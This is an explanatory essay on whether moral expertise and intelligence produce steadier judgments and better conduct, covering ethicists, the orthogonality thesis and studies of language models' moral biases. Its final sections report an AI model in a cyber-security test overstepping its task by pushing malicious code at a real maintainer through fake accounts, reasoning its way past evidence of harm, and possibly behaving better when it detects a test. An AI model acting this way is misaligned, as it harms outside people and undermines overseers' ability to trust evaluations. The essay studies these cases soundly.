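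Demaree-Cotton collected 30 statistically significant effects from experiments on moral judgment, including the first experiments on philosophers. On average, about 80 percent of people would have given the same answer whichever way the case was presented. Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested that a belief is unjustified if its chance of being wrong is as high as 45 percent. A 20 percent chance that the presentation determined the answer is well below that. Demaree-Cotton is inclined to think that 80 percent reliability is enough to justify a belief until a reason against it turns up, though she admits her intuitions about where to draw the line are not very strong.

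This is a good reply to an argument that rests on framing alone. It could even be stronger, because a person whose answer depends on the framing is wrong under only one of the two versions. If 20 percent of people are like this, and half of them see each version, framing causes about 10 errors per 100 judgments.

But the 80 percent figure measures only how consistent the answers were. The people who would have given the same answer either way may all have been wrong. Among the ethics specialists, 70 percent might have answered the same in both orders, yet the average error rate was at least 41 percent.

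Her average also depends on which studies she counted. She left out the original disease problem because it asks people to choose a program rather than judge it morally. In the 2015 study, which appeared after her survey, changing the wording of such problems shifted philosophers' choices by 47 percentage points, so only about 53 percent would have chosen the same program either way. If wording affects moral judgments about public policy as much as it affected those choices, 80 percent is too high.

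In ordinary life, several influences may also act at once. A voter may hear about a hospital closure from an angry friend who describes it in terms of lives lost, just after reading about a similar case. If three independent influences each had a 20 percent chance of determining her judgment, the chance that none of them did would be 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51 percent. Demaree-Cotton raises this worry herself and says no one had studied how such influences combine.

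Other evidence suggests that many everyday judgments are steadier than those in the experiments. In research outside ethics, framing effects shrink or disappear when people hold strong attitudes or are personally involved. Changing the wording would probably not persuade anyone that torturing a child is fine, for example. The trolley cases are strange and difficult, and few people have anything at stake in them.

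However, none of this helps the expertise defense much, because Demaree-Cotton's figures are similar for philosophers and other people. If the figures show that philosophers' intuitions are reliable enough to trust, they show the same for everyone's.

### Immune experts and informed experts

People who change their verdicts when only the order or wording of moral cases changes cannot be perfectly accurate, because the correct verdicts stay the same. If *s* is the share of people who would change their answer, the group's average accuracy can be at most 1 − *s*/2, or 85 percent when *s* is 30 percent. When *s* is zero, accuracy can be anywhere from 0 to 100 percent, because people can be consistently wrong.

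Two groups can therefore be equally swayed by the order of cases and still differ in accuracy. Suppose laypeople judge a case correctly 50 percent of the time when the cases come in one order and 70 percent in the other, while philosophers do so 70 and 90 percent of the time. Order shifts both groups by 20 points, but philosophers are right 80 percent of the time on average and laypeople only 60 percent. Bach gives a real example from chess. Masters who have just worked on an unrelated problem often abandon the correct solution to the next one, but nobody doubts that they understand chess better than beginners.

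A different version of the expertise defense uses this possibility. The researchers who proposed it distinguish "immune experts", who are less affected by irrelevant factors than other people are, from "informed experts", whose judgments are better for some other reason. A wrong label on an X-ray may mislead both a radiologist and a hospital visitor, but the radiologist still knows which shadows matter. If philosophers are informed experts, their case judgments could be preferable to the public's even if order and wording sway both groups equally. The second premise of the original defense would be false, but philosophers could still reject the conclusion that their judgments are no better than other people's.

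To test this, the researchers compared how well 484 philosophers and non-philosophers identified the information in a thought experiment that was relevant to judging it. People with doctorates in philosophy did slightly better than laypeople.

The result supports the idea that philosophers are better readers of thought experiments, but it is weak evidence about ethics. The cases came from the study of knowledge, mind and language, and included one about a man who looks at the only real barn in an area full of fake ones. Philosophers largely agree on which details of such a case readers are meant to notice, but in ethics they often disagree about which details are relevant. Someone who accepts the Doctrine of the Double Effect thinks it matters that the hiker's body stops the boxcar, while someone who cares only about the number of deaths does not. A test could not score one of them as better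 informed without assuming that one side of the dispute is right.

The chess example has the same limitation. We can tell from their wins that masters understand the game better, and without such results we could not tell an expert from someone who is confidently mistaken. The equal shifts in the experiments are compatible with philosophers being either more accurate than the public or less accurate.

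Some philosophers therefore want to examine expertise one skill at a time. *Philosophical Expertise Under the Microscope* (2018) argues that there are several types of expertise, so it should be neither defended nor rejected as a whole. Horvath and Wiegmann think that with enough data, someone might show that ethicists resist a particular influence under particular conditions, but they doubt whether this would satisfy defenders of the original argument or count as expertise. In their study, ethicists' judgments were fairly close to laypeople's, without the stark differences one would expect between experts and beginners in chess or mathematics.

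### What studying philosophy changes

The experiments on professionals compare people who have finished their training. To see what the training does, researchers at the University of Warsaw followed 226 undergraduates in philosophy or cognitive science. The students judged the same ten philosophical cases up to seven times, at the start of each semester and after the program ended.

The clearest changes came after the first semester, when the philosophy students had taken a course on the theory of knowledge. They became much less willing to say that the man looking at the real barn *knows* it is a barn. They also became less willing to say that someone has knowledge when a well-supported belief is true only by luck. The course had covered both cases, and the students moved toward the textbook answer in each. But their judgments changed little on another case about knowledge that the course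 had not covered. If they had acquired a general skill, their judgments of that case should have changed too.

The students' answers to the moral cases showed even less sign of a developing skill. In one case, by Judith Jarvis Thomson, you wake up connected to a famous violinist who will die if you disconnect yourself. Thomson thinks you have no duty to stay connected. During the year they studied ethics, the philosophy students moved toward thinking that you do have a duty, and then moved back. Their answers about the machine that offers a lifetime of pleasant but unreal experiences did not change detectably in the main analysis.

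The researchers favor the explanation that students adopt the accepted verdict on each case they study. This could still make their beliefs more accurate if the accepted verdicts are true, but it would not help them judge a new case. It also makes agreement among philosophers weaker evidence than it looks, because people who learned an answer from the same textbooks have not each confirmed it independently.

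The study has several limits. The cognitive science students also took philosophy courses, which would make any effect of the training harder to see. Three years may be too short for expertise to develop. The study measured how training changed the students' verdicts, but it did not vary the order or wording of the cases, so it could not test whether training made those verdicts steadier. On most questions the philosophy students were less confident than the others, which would be an advantage if it made them more careful about using their intuitions. But cautious people may simply be more likely to choose philosophy.

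There is better evidence that philosophy improves reasoning in general. *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?*, a 2024 review by Michael Prinzing and Michael Vazquez, had found the earlier evidence inconclusive. One analysis of 52 studies, for instance, did not find that critical thinking improved more in philosophy courses than in others. Much of the apparent advantage came from who enrolls. Students in the first week of an introductory course already did far better than most people on questions with a tempting wrong answer, such as how long 100 machines take to make 100 widgets if 5 machines make 5 widgets in 5 minutes. (The answer is 5 minutes.)

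*Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers* (Prinzing and Vazquez, 2025) analyzed records of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 who majored in philosophy. It compared students' results at the end of college after adjusting for their scores at the start, which removes much of the effect of talent and earlier schooling.

| Measure at the end of college | Philosophy majors compared with others, in standard deviations | Rank among majors |
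|---|---|---|
| Verbal reasoning (graduate school test) | +0.48 | 1st of 57 |
| Law school admission test | +0.35 | 1st of 57 |
| Self-reported habits of mind, such as curiosity | +0.24 | 1st of 62 |
| Self-reported openness to other views | +0.21 | 6th of 62 |
| Mathematical reasoning (graduate school test) | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |

On the law school test, the adjusted averages were 157 for philosophy majors and 155 for the rest. These gains are modest, but they are more convincing than a comparison of unadjusted scores. The lack of an advantage in mathematics also counts against the idea that philosophy just attracts students who are good at every test. The adjustment is weakest for logic, because the college entrance test used as the baseline had no section on logical reasoning. Students who were already good at logic may have chosen philosophy and then done well on the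 law school test without improving.

None of these outcomes is a moral judgment. On the law school test, people typically have to work out what follows from some premises, and the examiners know the answer. Skill at such questions should help an ethicist see what a principle implies and notice when two of her beliefs conflict, but it would not be enough for her to determine which belief to give up. The philosophers in the 2015 study, nearly all of whom had doctorates, presumably had plenty of this skill, yet the order of two stories still changed their ratings.

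The data also cannot show whether philosophy majors go on to use their abilities to serve truth and justice or their own gain, as Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) say in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, a summary of the research for general readers.

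## What the findings imply about a highly intelligent AI

Some people expect a sufficiently intelligent AI to be good because it is intelligent. Their argument concerns minds in general, so it should also apply to people who are unusually practiced in moral reasoning, and ethicists offer a way to test parts of it. In outline it has three steps:

1. Greater intelligence brings better moral reasoning.
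2. Better moral reasoning brings truer moral beliefs.
3. Truer moral beliefs bring better conduct.

An online essay, *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false*, defends a similar argument. It assumes moral realism, the view that some moral claims are objectively true. It argues that intelligent agents tend to have true beliefs, and therefore true moral beliefs, and that believing an act is wrong is a strong motive not to do it. These are claims about tendencies, so a single intelligent agent who acts immorally does not refute them.

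The studies of ethicists provide almost no evidence about whether intelligence improves moral reasoning. Ethicists and chemists at the same university differ in what they study, and nobody has shown that either group is more intelligent. The closest evidence is that philosophy majors improve in verbal reasoning, but that finding concerns the effects of training rather than intelligence.

The experiments on order and wording bear more directly on whether better reasoning leads to truer beliefs. Philosophers do well on reasoning tests that have known answers, yet irrelevant factors swayed their judgments about as much as other academics'. People who reason well therefore still make some errors, at least in hard and unfamiliar cases. This is moderate evidence against the idea that good reasoners reliably reach moral truth. It is much weaker evidence against the idea that they get somewhat closer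 to it, because irrelevant factors can sway two groups equally even when one group is more accurate.

The evidence is strongest on the link between belief and conduct. In the American survey, ethicists condemned eating meat far more often than professors outside philosophy but reported eating only a little less of it. Across all the issues, the correlation between their opinions and conduct was 0.20. Nobody knows whether the stricter opinions are truer, so the survey tests whether people act on their moral beliefs, true or false, and it found that they do so only to a limited degree.

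If intelligence affects conduct only through moral reasoning and belief, its effect may be very small. Suppose intelligence correlates at 0.7 with moral reasoning, moral reasoning at 0.7 with true belief, and belief at 0.20 with conduct. If these relationships are also linear, the correlation between intelligence and conduct would be 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.2, or about 0.1, and intelligence would account for about 1 percent of the variation in conduct. The two figures of 0.7 are invented, and 0.20 may be too low because short questionnaires measure opinions crudely.

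Even so, a small correlation among people does not show how a system far more intelligent than any person would behave. With a correlation of 0.1, a person who is one standard deviation more intelligent behaves a tenth of a standard deviation better on average. If that relationship held far beyond the human range, a system ten standard deviations above the average person in intelligence would behave one standard deviation better, but human data cannot show whether it would hold.

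### Possible minds and likely ones

The usual reply to the optimist is the orthogonality thesis. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) argues that a mind of nearly any intelligence could have nearly any final goal, meaning a goal it wants for its own sake. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A system that is highly intelligent in this sense could devote itself to counting the grains of sand on Boracay or making as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom allows a few exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long.

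The thesis claims only that such combinations are logically possible, so the conduct of ethicists can neither prove nor refute it. Even if every ethicist behaved well, a wicked one would still be possible. A wicked ethicist would show only one combination, at a human level of intelligence, whereas the thesis covers nearly every combination in every kind of mind.

The evidence on ethicists bears instead on the further claim that capable systems will *tend* to be good. A person can accept both this claim and the orthogonality thesis, and the computer scientist Scott Aaronson comes close to doing so. In *Why am I not terrified of AI?*, written while he was working on safety at OpenAI, he grants that a superintelligence (an intellect far beyond any human's) could care only about paperclips. But he rejects what he calls the "practically-relevant version" of the thesis, because he thinks intelligence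 and good goals normally occur together unless something has separated them.

Someone who expects a superintelligence to be dangerous also needs more than the orthogonality thesis, because the thesis implies only that bad goals are possible, not that they are likely. Similarly, knowing that an ethicist could be wicked doesn't help a student judge whether to expect one who is.

### Reasons to expect a good AI

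Aaronson argues from history that education has improved people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them, for instance by widening their sympathies and helping to end slavery. He also thinks the academics who supported Nazism were mostly second-rate, and that leading figures such as Max Planck and David Hilbert despised it. He names the physicists Werner Heisenberg and Pascual Jordan as two of the few exceptions.

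This is weak evidence, since Aaronson offers examples rather than a count. A count does exist for German philosophy professors, and more than a third of those who were free to join the Nazi party did. Aaronson replies, in effect, that the philosophers who joined were not first-rate, and that Martin Heidegger is just the sort he would have expected to join. But anyone who decides which thinkers were first-rate after learning which side they took can find the pattern he is looking for. Also, many of the scientists Aaronson lists as having helped the Allies were Jewish, and so had reasons to oppose Hitler that did not depend on their intelligence.

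Aaronson has since become more cautious. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, his response to the book of that name about the dangers of AI, he writes that he does not know whether an AI's goals are orthogonal to its abilities in the sense that will matter in practice.

The economist Scott Sumner also thinks agents tend to behave better as they become more intelligent. *Are Intelligent Agents More Ethical?* replies that advanced agents may well cooperate with one another but may not include humans in that cooperation. The essay compares our position to that of chickens, arguing that people are mostly aware of the moral objections to factory farming, but that cost influences how they treat chickens more than ethical insight does.

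In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) examine the standard argument that superintelligent AI threatens human survival. The argument assumes that such an AI would escape human control and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal (the orthogonality thesis). They think it uses "intelligence" in a different sense for each assumption. The first requires general intelligence like ours but greater, while the second is plausible only for instrumental intelligence, the ability to pursue a given goal.

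Müller and Cannon consider the ability to step back from a task part of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child, for example, may decide that the point is for both to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon imagine a superintelligent system that plays the board game Go. If it can think beyond the game enough to realize that it can't win once somebody switches it off, why couldn't it also realize that some things matter more than winning?

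Müller and Cannon conclude that the standard argument fails, not that a superintelligence would be good. They remark that there are some arguments for thinking human extinction would be ethically best, though they do not endorse that view. An AI that reasoned about ethics better than we do might reach conclusions we would hate.

In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), Peter Railton, a philosopher at the University of Michigan, explores a possible "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to what matters morally. Infants learn about the world partly by modeling what other people want and believe. By age three or four, children question rules from people in authority if they think the rules are harmful or unfair. If an AI acquired its moral sensitivity through the same learning as its other abilities, engineers could not easily remove that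 sensitivity without damaging those abilities.

As further evidence, Railton points to people with psychopathy, who tend to struggle with attention, impulse control and foreseeing harm, even to themselves. He admits that "Machiavellian" people can be intelligent and successful, but argues that they exploit communities of knowledge that they could not build. For example, self-driving cars would learn to drive safely much faster if they pooled their data than if each used its own to gain an advantage. This is a good reason to expect intelligent agents to cooperate with someone, but copies of a single AI could pool everything they learned with one another and care about nobody else.

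### Knowing what is right and wanting to do it

In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (2024), Leonard Dung replies that these arguments misread the orthogonality thesis, which separates intelligence from final goals, not from moral reasoning. A superintelligence might write better ethics papers than anyone alive and have no interest in acting on them. If its only final goal is to make paperclips, it will normally have no reason to adopt a better goal, because doing so would lead to fewer paperclips. In a summary for general readers, Dung compares this to wanting your football team to win. If you acquired a different goal, you might join the other side, which would make your team less likely to win.

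The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström had already given Müller and Cannon a similar answer in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). He argues that an AI wondering whether preserving ecosystems is a better goal than making paperclips needs a standard of "better", and its current standard is the number of paperclips. He describes one kind of exception. A more powerful AI might offer to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if the first AI adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds if the first AI refuses. The first AI would then change its goal because doing so would result in more paperclips.

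This reasoning explains why a bad goal would last once an AI had one, but not how likely an AI is to acquire one. It also assumes the AI has a definite final goal to protect. Häggström thinks people revise their goals partly because they do not clearly know what their final goals are. Aaronson suggests future AIs may be similar, with partial or changeable goals. Such an AI might revise its goals on reflection, as people do.

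Dung's own evidence that an AI's goals can vary independently of its abilities comes from reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding some of its behavior. Researchers can train a system to maximize almost any reward, including a badly chosen one. Some game-playing systems have learned to collect points by moving in circles instead of playing the game as its designers intended. Dung leaves open whether training with almost any reward could also produce the broad abilities of a superintelligence.

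The optimist can appeal to moral internalism to link moral knowledge to motivation. In its strong form, this view holds that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something necessarily has some motivation to do it. If moral truths exist, a superintelligence can know them, and strong internalism is true, then it seems that a superintelligence must be motivated to act morally.

Each of these premises is fairly popular on its own. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, 65 percent of specialists in metaethics, the study of what morality is, accepted or leaned toward moral realism, and 41 percent accepted or leaned toward internalism. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 27 percent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to reject internalism, so the true share is probably lower. Many internalists also claim only that moral judgments motivate people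 who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a superintelligence might be neither.

Dung grants strong internalism for the sake of argument and still finds no guarantee that a superintelligence would behave morally. A professor of moral philosophy might understand the subject superbly, give excellent advice, and feel no motivation at all to behave morally. Strong internalists usually accept that there can be such a person, but deny that the professor *genuinely judges* that anything is wrong. On one account, the professor uses the word "wrong" without really meaning it. A superintelligence could likewise tell us that killing is wrong and then turn us all into paperclips. Internalists would say that it had not made a sincere moral judgment, but Dung remarks that this is not comforting.

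Unlike Dung's professor, the ethicists in the surveys seem to have been motivated somewhat by their opinions, since those who condemned eating meat ate less of it. Their conduct is also compatible with strong internalism, because a sincere judgment could give an ethicist some motivation to avoid meat, and hunger could outweigh it. But the surveys do suggest that even an AI with sincere moral judgments might often act against them.

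### Where the comparison with ethicists breaks down

Researchers found no large benefit from specializing in ethics, but this is only indirect evidence against a benefit from intelligence. They compared people with different specialties, while the optimist's argument is about different levels of intelligence. Even if a decade of studying ethics does not make a professor kinder than a chemist, a far more intelligent mind might still be kinder than both.

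The ethicists' ordinary decency should not reassure anyone about AI either. Professors in every department mostly answered their students and cleared away their cups, so whatever made the ethicists decent was probably there before they studied ethics. An AI might lack whatever that was. Bostrom points out that an artificial mind need not care at all about loyalty, reputation or fairness. He adds that even people as different as the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill have very similar minds compared with the full range of possible minds.

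This also weakens the optimist's appeal to education. A commenter on *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay that defends a version of the optimistic argument, observes that most people already have some moral goals, which knowledge helps them achieve. A child who learns that stealing causes suffering may stop, but only if the child cares about suffering. By the same reasoning, even if ethicists had behaved much better than other professors, this would have been weak evidence about a machine that did not start with human sympathies.

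Other differences favor the optimist. People have appetites and habits, such as a taste for beef, before they begin to study ethics, and these can outweigh what they learn in a seminar. An AI might acquire its motives and its moral judgments in the same training. Railton raises the possibility that AI systems could learn moral sensitivity along with their other abilities. An AI's conduct might then match its judgments more closely than an ethicist's does, though Railton does not claim this.

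Training what an AI says about ethics together with how it behaves does not ensure that the two match. If trainers reward an AI for what it writes about lying, it may learn to write well about lying and still lie. Dung suggests that if an external reward largely fixes an AI's goals, those goals may be more independent of its intelligence than a person's are.

*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* argues that most humans suffer from weakness of will, the failure to do what one believes one has most reason to do, but that a fully rational AI would not. If so, an ethicist who condemns eating steak but eats it anyway is a poor guide to how such an AI would act on its beliefs. However, freedom from weakness of will makes an agent behave better only if the agent is trying to do the right thing. A paperclip maximizer would pursue paperclips with the same resolve. Häggström says that one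 of the closest human approximations to such dedication is an addict who robs his poor old mother to buy heroin.

An AI could also check which of its case judgments depend on how the cases are presented. Five cases can appear in 120 orders, and if each case has two wordings, there are 120 × 32, or 3,840, versions of the questionnaire. An AI could answer each version with no memory of the others, which no philosopher could do. None of the researchers discussed here proposes this test, but it would directly address the unsteadiness found in philosophers' judgments.

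Such a test would improve accuracy less than one might hope. If the trolley question has a correct answer, at least 26 in every 100 judgments by the ethics specialists tested in 2015 would still have been wrong after removing the errors due to order. The AI would also need a way to choose between its conflicting verdicts, and the most frequent one may not be true. It could vary only the factors that it already considered irrelevant, so rewording the cases would not settle moral questions such as whether it matters that the man on the footbridge dies as a means.

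### What people infer from a machine's intelligence

Many people who haven't studied any of these arguments seem to expect an intelligent machine to be moral. *Is An Intelligent Machine A Moral Machine?* (Myers and Everett, 2026) reports nine preregistered studies with 3,895 participants, mainly British. In several of them, participants read about an AI or a man whose intelligence suddenly rose from very low to superhuman. They expected both to become more moral as a result, and in one study of 739 people, they expected a larger change in the AI.

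"More moral" could mean only better informed about morality. In three later studies, Myers and Everett therefore told participants that intelligence meant only the ability to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. They asked separately about moral competence (such as understanding moral norms and predicting harm) and moral motivation (such as wanting to help others and avoid harming them). The table gives approximate changes, inferred from the reported statistics, for one of these studies, which had 362 participants.

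| Change after the rise in intelligence, on a seven-point scale | Tom | OmegaAI |
|---|---|---|
| Moral competence | +2.4 | +2.5 |
| Moral motivation | +0.8 | +1.8 |
| Trustworthiness | +0.2 | +2.0 |

It is reasonable to expect a more intelligent agent to understand moral norms better, but much less reasonable to expect it to care more about them, because under the definition participants had just read, OmegaAI had only become better at pursuing whatever goals it had. Participants did not seem to be merely rating everything higher, because when asked directly in the final study what the rise in intelligence would change, they again said that moral motivation would increase.

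The result for motivation may be somewhat inflated. One of its three questions was whether the agent was concerned to be unbiased and impartial, which people may expect of any machine that works properly. Participants may also have assumed that OmegaAI's developers wanted it to behave ethically. Myers and Everett consider this possibility but point out that the story mentioned only a breakthrough in intelligence.

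Greater intelligence made AI seem more dangerous to participants in some studies, less dangerous in others, and no different in the rest. In the final study, people expected the same change to make OmegaAI both more trustworthy and more dangerous, presumably because a more capable agent can do more harm if it has bad aims.

These studies measure what people believe about AI, not whether those beliefs are correct. Myers and Everett accept that among current systems, more capable models tend to agree more closely with human moral intuitions. They attribute this largely to deliberate, expensive safety training rather than to intelligence. They worry that people who credit intelligence will see less need to pay for the training.

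## Whether AI models judge steadily and act on their judgments

Researchers now also put moral cases to AI systems, mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These models generate text and can also carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. They are easier to test than ethicists in one respect, because a researcher can put both versions of a question to a model in separate conversations and see whether its verdict changes. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's experiments, no philosopher answered the same pair of cases in both orders.

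### A habit of answering "no"

Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, compared models with people on realistic dilemmas. The preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, lists the models as GPT-4, Llama 3 and Claude 3. In the first study, the models and a representative sample of 285 Americans considered the same 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people in dilemmas that set self-interest against the greater good. When a dilemma set the costs and benefits of an act against a moral rule, the models showed a stronger omission bias, a tendency to prefer inaction even when acting would do no more harm.

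In a second study, with 490 participants, Cheung and colleagues found the omission bias again. They also found that every model except GPT-4o tended to answer "no", a bias that people did not share, so rephrasing a question about the same act could reverse the advice. For example, such a model might say no to someone who asks whether to report a colleague, and no again if the same person asks whether to keep quiet.

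The second bias is more clearly an error, because it can't matter morally whether the right answer to a question is "yes" or "no". The first bias, a preference for inaction, may reflect a moral view, since many philosophers think that doing harm is worse than allowing it.

Lee, Song and colleagues (2026), in *OMIT the Action*, tried to separate a preference for inaction from a preference about the outcome. In one of their scenarios, a friend could kill a badly injured deer to end its suffering. In the first version, the friend is waiting for your approval. Would you give it? In the second, the friend is about to kill the deer. Would you stop the friend? Someone who wants the deer killed should answer yes and then no, and someone who doesn't should answer the reverse. Answering no both times leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second.

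The table shows how eight models answered 218 such pairs. The number after some names is the model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts.

| Model | "No" both times | "Yes" both times | Same outcome both times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (12) | 55% | 1% | 44% |
| Gemma 3 (27) | 30% | 5% | 66% |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 49% | 5% | 46% |
| Llama 3.1 (70) | 11% | 5% | 84% |
| Qwen3.5 (9) | 27% | 8% | 64% |
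| Qwen3.5 (27) | 17% | 1% | 82% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45% | 2% | 53% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6% | 23% | 71% |

Random answers would produce the same outcome in half of the pairs, and the smaller Gemma and Llama models did slightly worse than that. In all three families, the larger model was more consistent. Gemini had the least omission bias, but it often answered yes both times, so its answers conflicted more often than those of the larger Llama and Qwen models.

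These rates would be lower on ordinary questions. Lee and colleagues kept only scenarios on which simulated followers of different moral theories consistently favored opposite outcomes. Omission bias averaged about 30 percent on those scenarios and 17 percent on a random selection from the full set. Also, "no" meant inaction in both versions of each scenario, so a model that simply tends to answer "no" would appear to prefer inaction. And a person who thinks the deer is the friend's business could sensibly answer "no" both times.

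Prompts that encouraged the models to consider moral principles before answering reduced omission bias and made the models more consistent, though when omission bias fell, the models sometimes answered "yes" both times more often. A similar request did not reduce order effects in philosophers. The two experiments tested different biases, so they don't show that models reflect better than philosophers do.

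### Labels, emotions and points of view

Some of the changes that sway models are more trivial than any tested on philosophers in these experiments. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers were highly sensitive to changes as small as relabeling "Case 1" and "Case 2" as "(A)" and "(B)". They concluded that earlier claims about the models' moral views could not be upheld, because the presentation of the options had influenced the answers. Researchers often present each pair of options in both orders to address this, as *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) does with its questions about which of two acts is worse. That makes the average fairer, but a person who asks a chatbot for advice usually sees only one order.

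*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models on disputes from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. Surface edits to the stories had comparatively little effect on the verdicts, but changing the point of view had a large effect. The required answer format also affected whether a model blamed the narrator. Point of view can be relevant, since people who tell their own stories may leave out the worst parts, but a verdict that depends on the answer format is much harder to defend.

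*Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) found that positive emotions made seven models judge acts more acceptable, while negative emotions did the opposite. The effect reversed up to 20 percent of yes-or-no verdicts.

Such influences affect people too. In a human survey reported in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026), each of three changes of context made people more inclined to favor breaking a moral rule. Cheung and colleagues found more omission bias in models than in people, but *Do large language models rank moral values?* says it is unsettled whether order and wording generally affect models more than people.

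More capable models seem to be steadier. Omission bias fell with size in every family that Lee and colleagues tested, and emotion swayed the more capable models less. The strongest models of late 2026 are therefore probably steadier than the far less capable ones in the table, but these results don't show by how much. The improvement may also differ from one influence to another, as it did in *Consistency Is Not Validity*.

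### Attacking what it called a real person

The most detailed evidence on whether AI models act on their judgments comes from a test that went wrong. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, was measuring how well AI models could break into simulated computer networks. It had deliberately left internet access on and the usual safeguards off. One of the models was Mythos 5, from the American company Anthropic. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of its task in nine of 43 runs, in ways that affected real people and organizations.

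In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a software project unrelated to the test and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm. The model had described its target as a simulated "persona". If it sincerely but mistakenly believed this, its conduct would be weak evidence of whether it acts on its moral judgments.

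In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, a study for AISI, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation by replaying the incident in a simulation with no internet access. They restarted the model from a summary of its work, at the point where it was about to submit the code. To the summary they added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. Then they either let the model continue or asked it directly about the target.

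With about four additions of information about the victim, Mythos 5 began to answer more often than not that the attack would harm a real person and was outside its task. Yet even with all 16 additions, it continued the attack in every sample. When the researchers also inserted an explicit instruction not to attack, it attacked in only 3 of 25 samples, though any attack after such an instruction is troubling.

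Other models, like Mythos 5, acted against their stated judgments. Six of the seven models in this part of the study frequently attacked in circumstances where they said, when asked, that attacking would harm real people. The size of the gap depended on the question, however. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, three models showed a clear gap. Because wording can affect a model's stated opinion, that opinion is an unreliable standard for measuring its conduct.

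In the runs where the models attacked, the reasoning they wrote out as they worked mentioned possible harm to real people 11 to 57 percent of the time, depending on the model. So in many runs, the model may not have considered the harm until someone asked. Similarly, a professor might agree that students deserve replies but not think about it while clearing an inbox.

When Mythos 5 discussed the question, it often gave bad reasons for doubting that the maintainer was real. For instance, it treated a file written for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI, though human programmers use such assistants too. All the clearly invalid reasons that Järviniemi and colleagues found, in any model, supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. They call this "motivated reasoning", and it resembles the rationalization that Schwitzgebel and Ellis describe in people. The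 replays come close to applying one of Schwitzgebel and Ellis's tests to conduct, because the attack continued after the additions removed the excuse.

### Better behavior or better detection of tests

In a second experiment, Järviniemi and colleagues tested eight models in 100 simulated scenarios where they could attack outsiders to complete a task. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60 percent of its runs, compared with 8 percent for Anthropic's earlier Opus 4.8 and 1 percent or less for three newer Anthropic models. Among OpenAI's models, by contrast, the rate rose with each version, from zero for GPT-5.5 to 7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32 percent for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-5.5 usually gave a practical obstacle as its reason for not attacking, which makes its record less impressive.

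The newer Anthropic models also reasoned much more often that they might be in an alignment test, which checks whether models behave as their developers intend. Mythos 5 did so in 2 percent of its runs. The newer models' improvement may therefore mean that they are less willing to harm people, or that they are equally willing but better at recognizing a test. Only the first explanation gives reason to expect good conduct outside the test. Schwitzgebel and Rust largely avoided this problem because professors had no reason to think that a student's question about office hours was part of an experiment.

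A model that believes its surroundings are simulated may attack because it thinks nobody can get hurt, which could distort the results in the other direction. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89 percent of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated. Its 32 percent attack rate may therefore overstate how often it would attack real people, though the attacks were still outside its instructions.

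Anthropic ran its own replays and called Mythos 5's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". According to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026), the model began the attack in 83 percent of replays that started from an early point. When Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people, the figure fell to 13 percent. Once the attack was under way, Mythos 5 stopped in 2 percent of replays, or 5 percent when edits showed it was dealing with real developers. Anthropic suggests that a kind of "momentum" had built up.

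These results help to explain AISI's. AISI supplied its information when the model was about to submit the code, and by then almost nothing except a direct order made it stop. Anthropic's successful edit came earlier and put the concern into the model's own reasoning instead of presenting it as a fact about the target. Either difference could explain the different results.

In Anthropic's replays, newer models began the attack between 0 and 13 percent of the time. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic thinks better training may have contributed, while AISI cannot rule out that the models detected the test. Anthropic benefits commercially from the first explanation, and neither organization has shown which is right. The size of the improvement also varies with the scenario. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude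 Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* describes another Anthropic assessment, in which Mythos 5.1 took severely harmful actions in about 30 percent of simulated runs, down from roughly 80 percent for its predecessor.

### Training for practice instead of theory

In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out the character and conduct it wants from its Claude models, Anthropic generally favors good values and judgment over strict rules. By good values it means "genuine care and ethical motivation", together with the practical wisdom to apply them in real situations. In a passage that the blogger thezvi quotes in *The Claude Constitution's Ethical Framework*, Anthropic says it is less interested in Claude's "ethical theorizing" than in its "ethical practice", or knowing how to be ethical in a specific context. It hopes that Claude, like a person, can be ethical without first settling the hard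 questions of philosophy.

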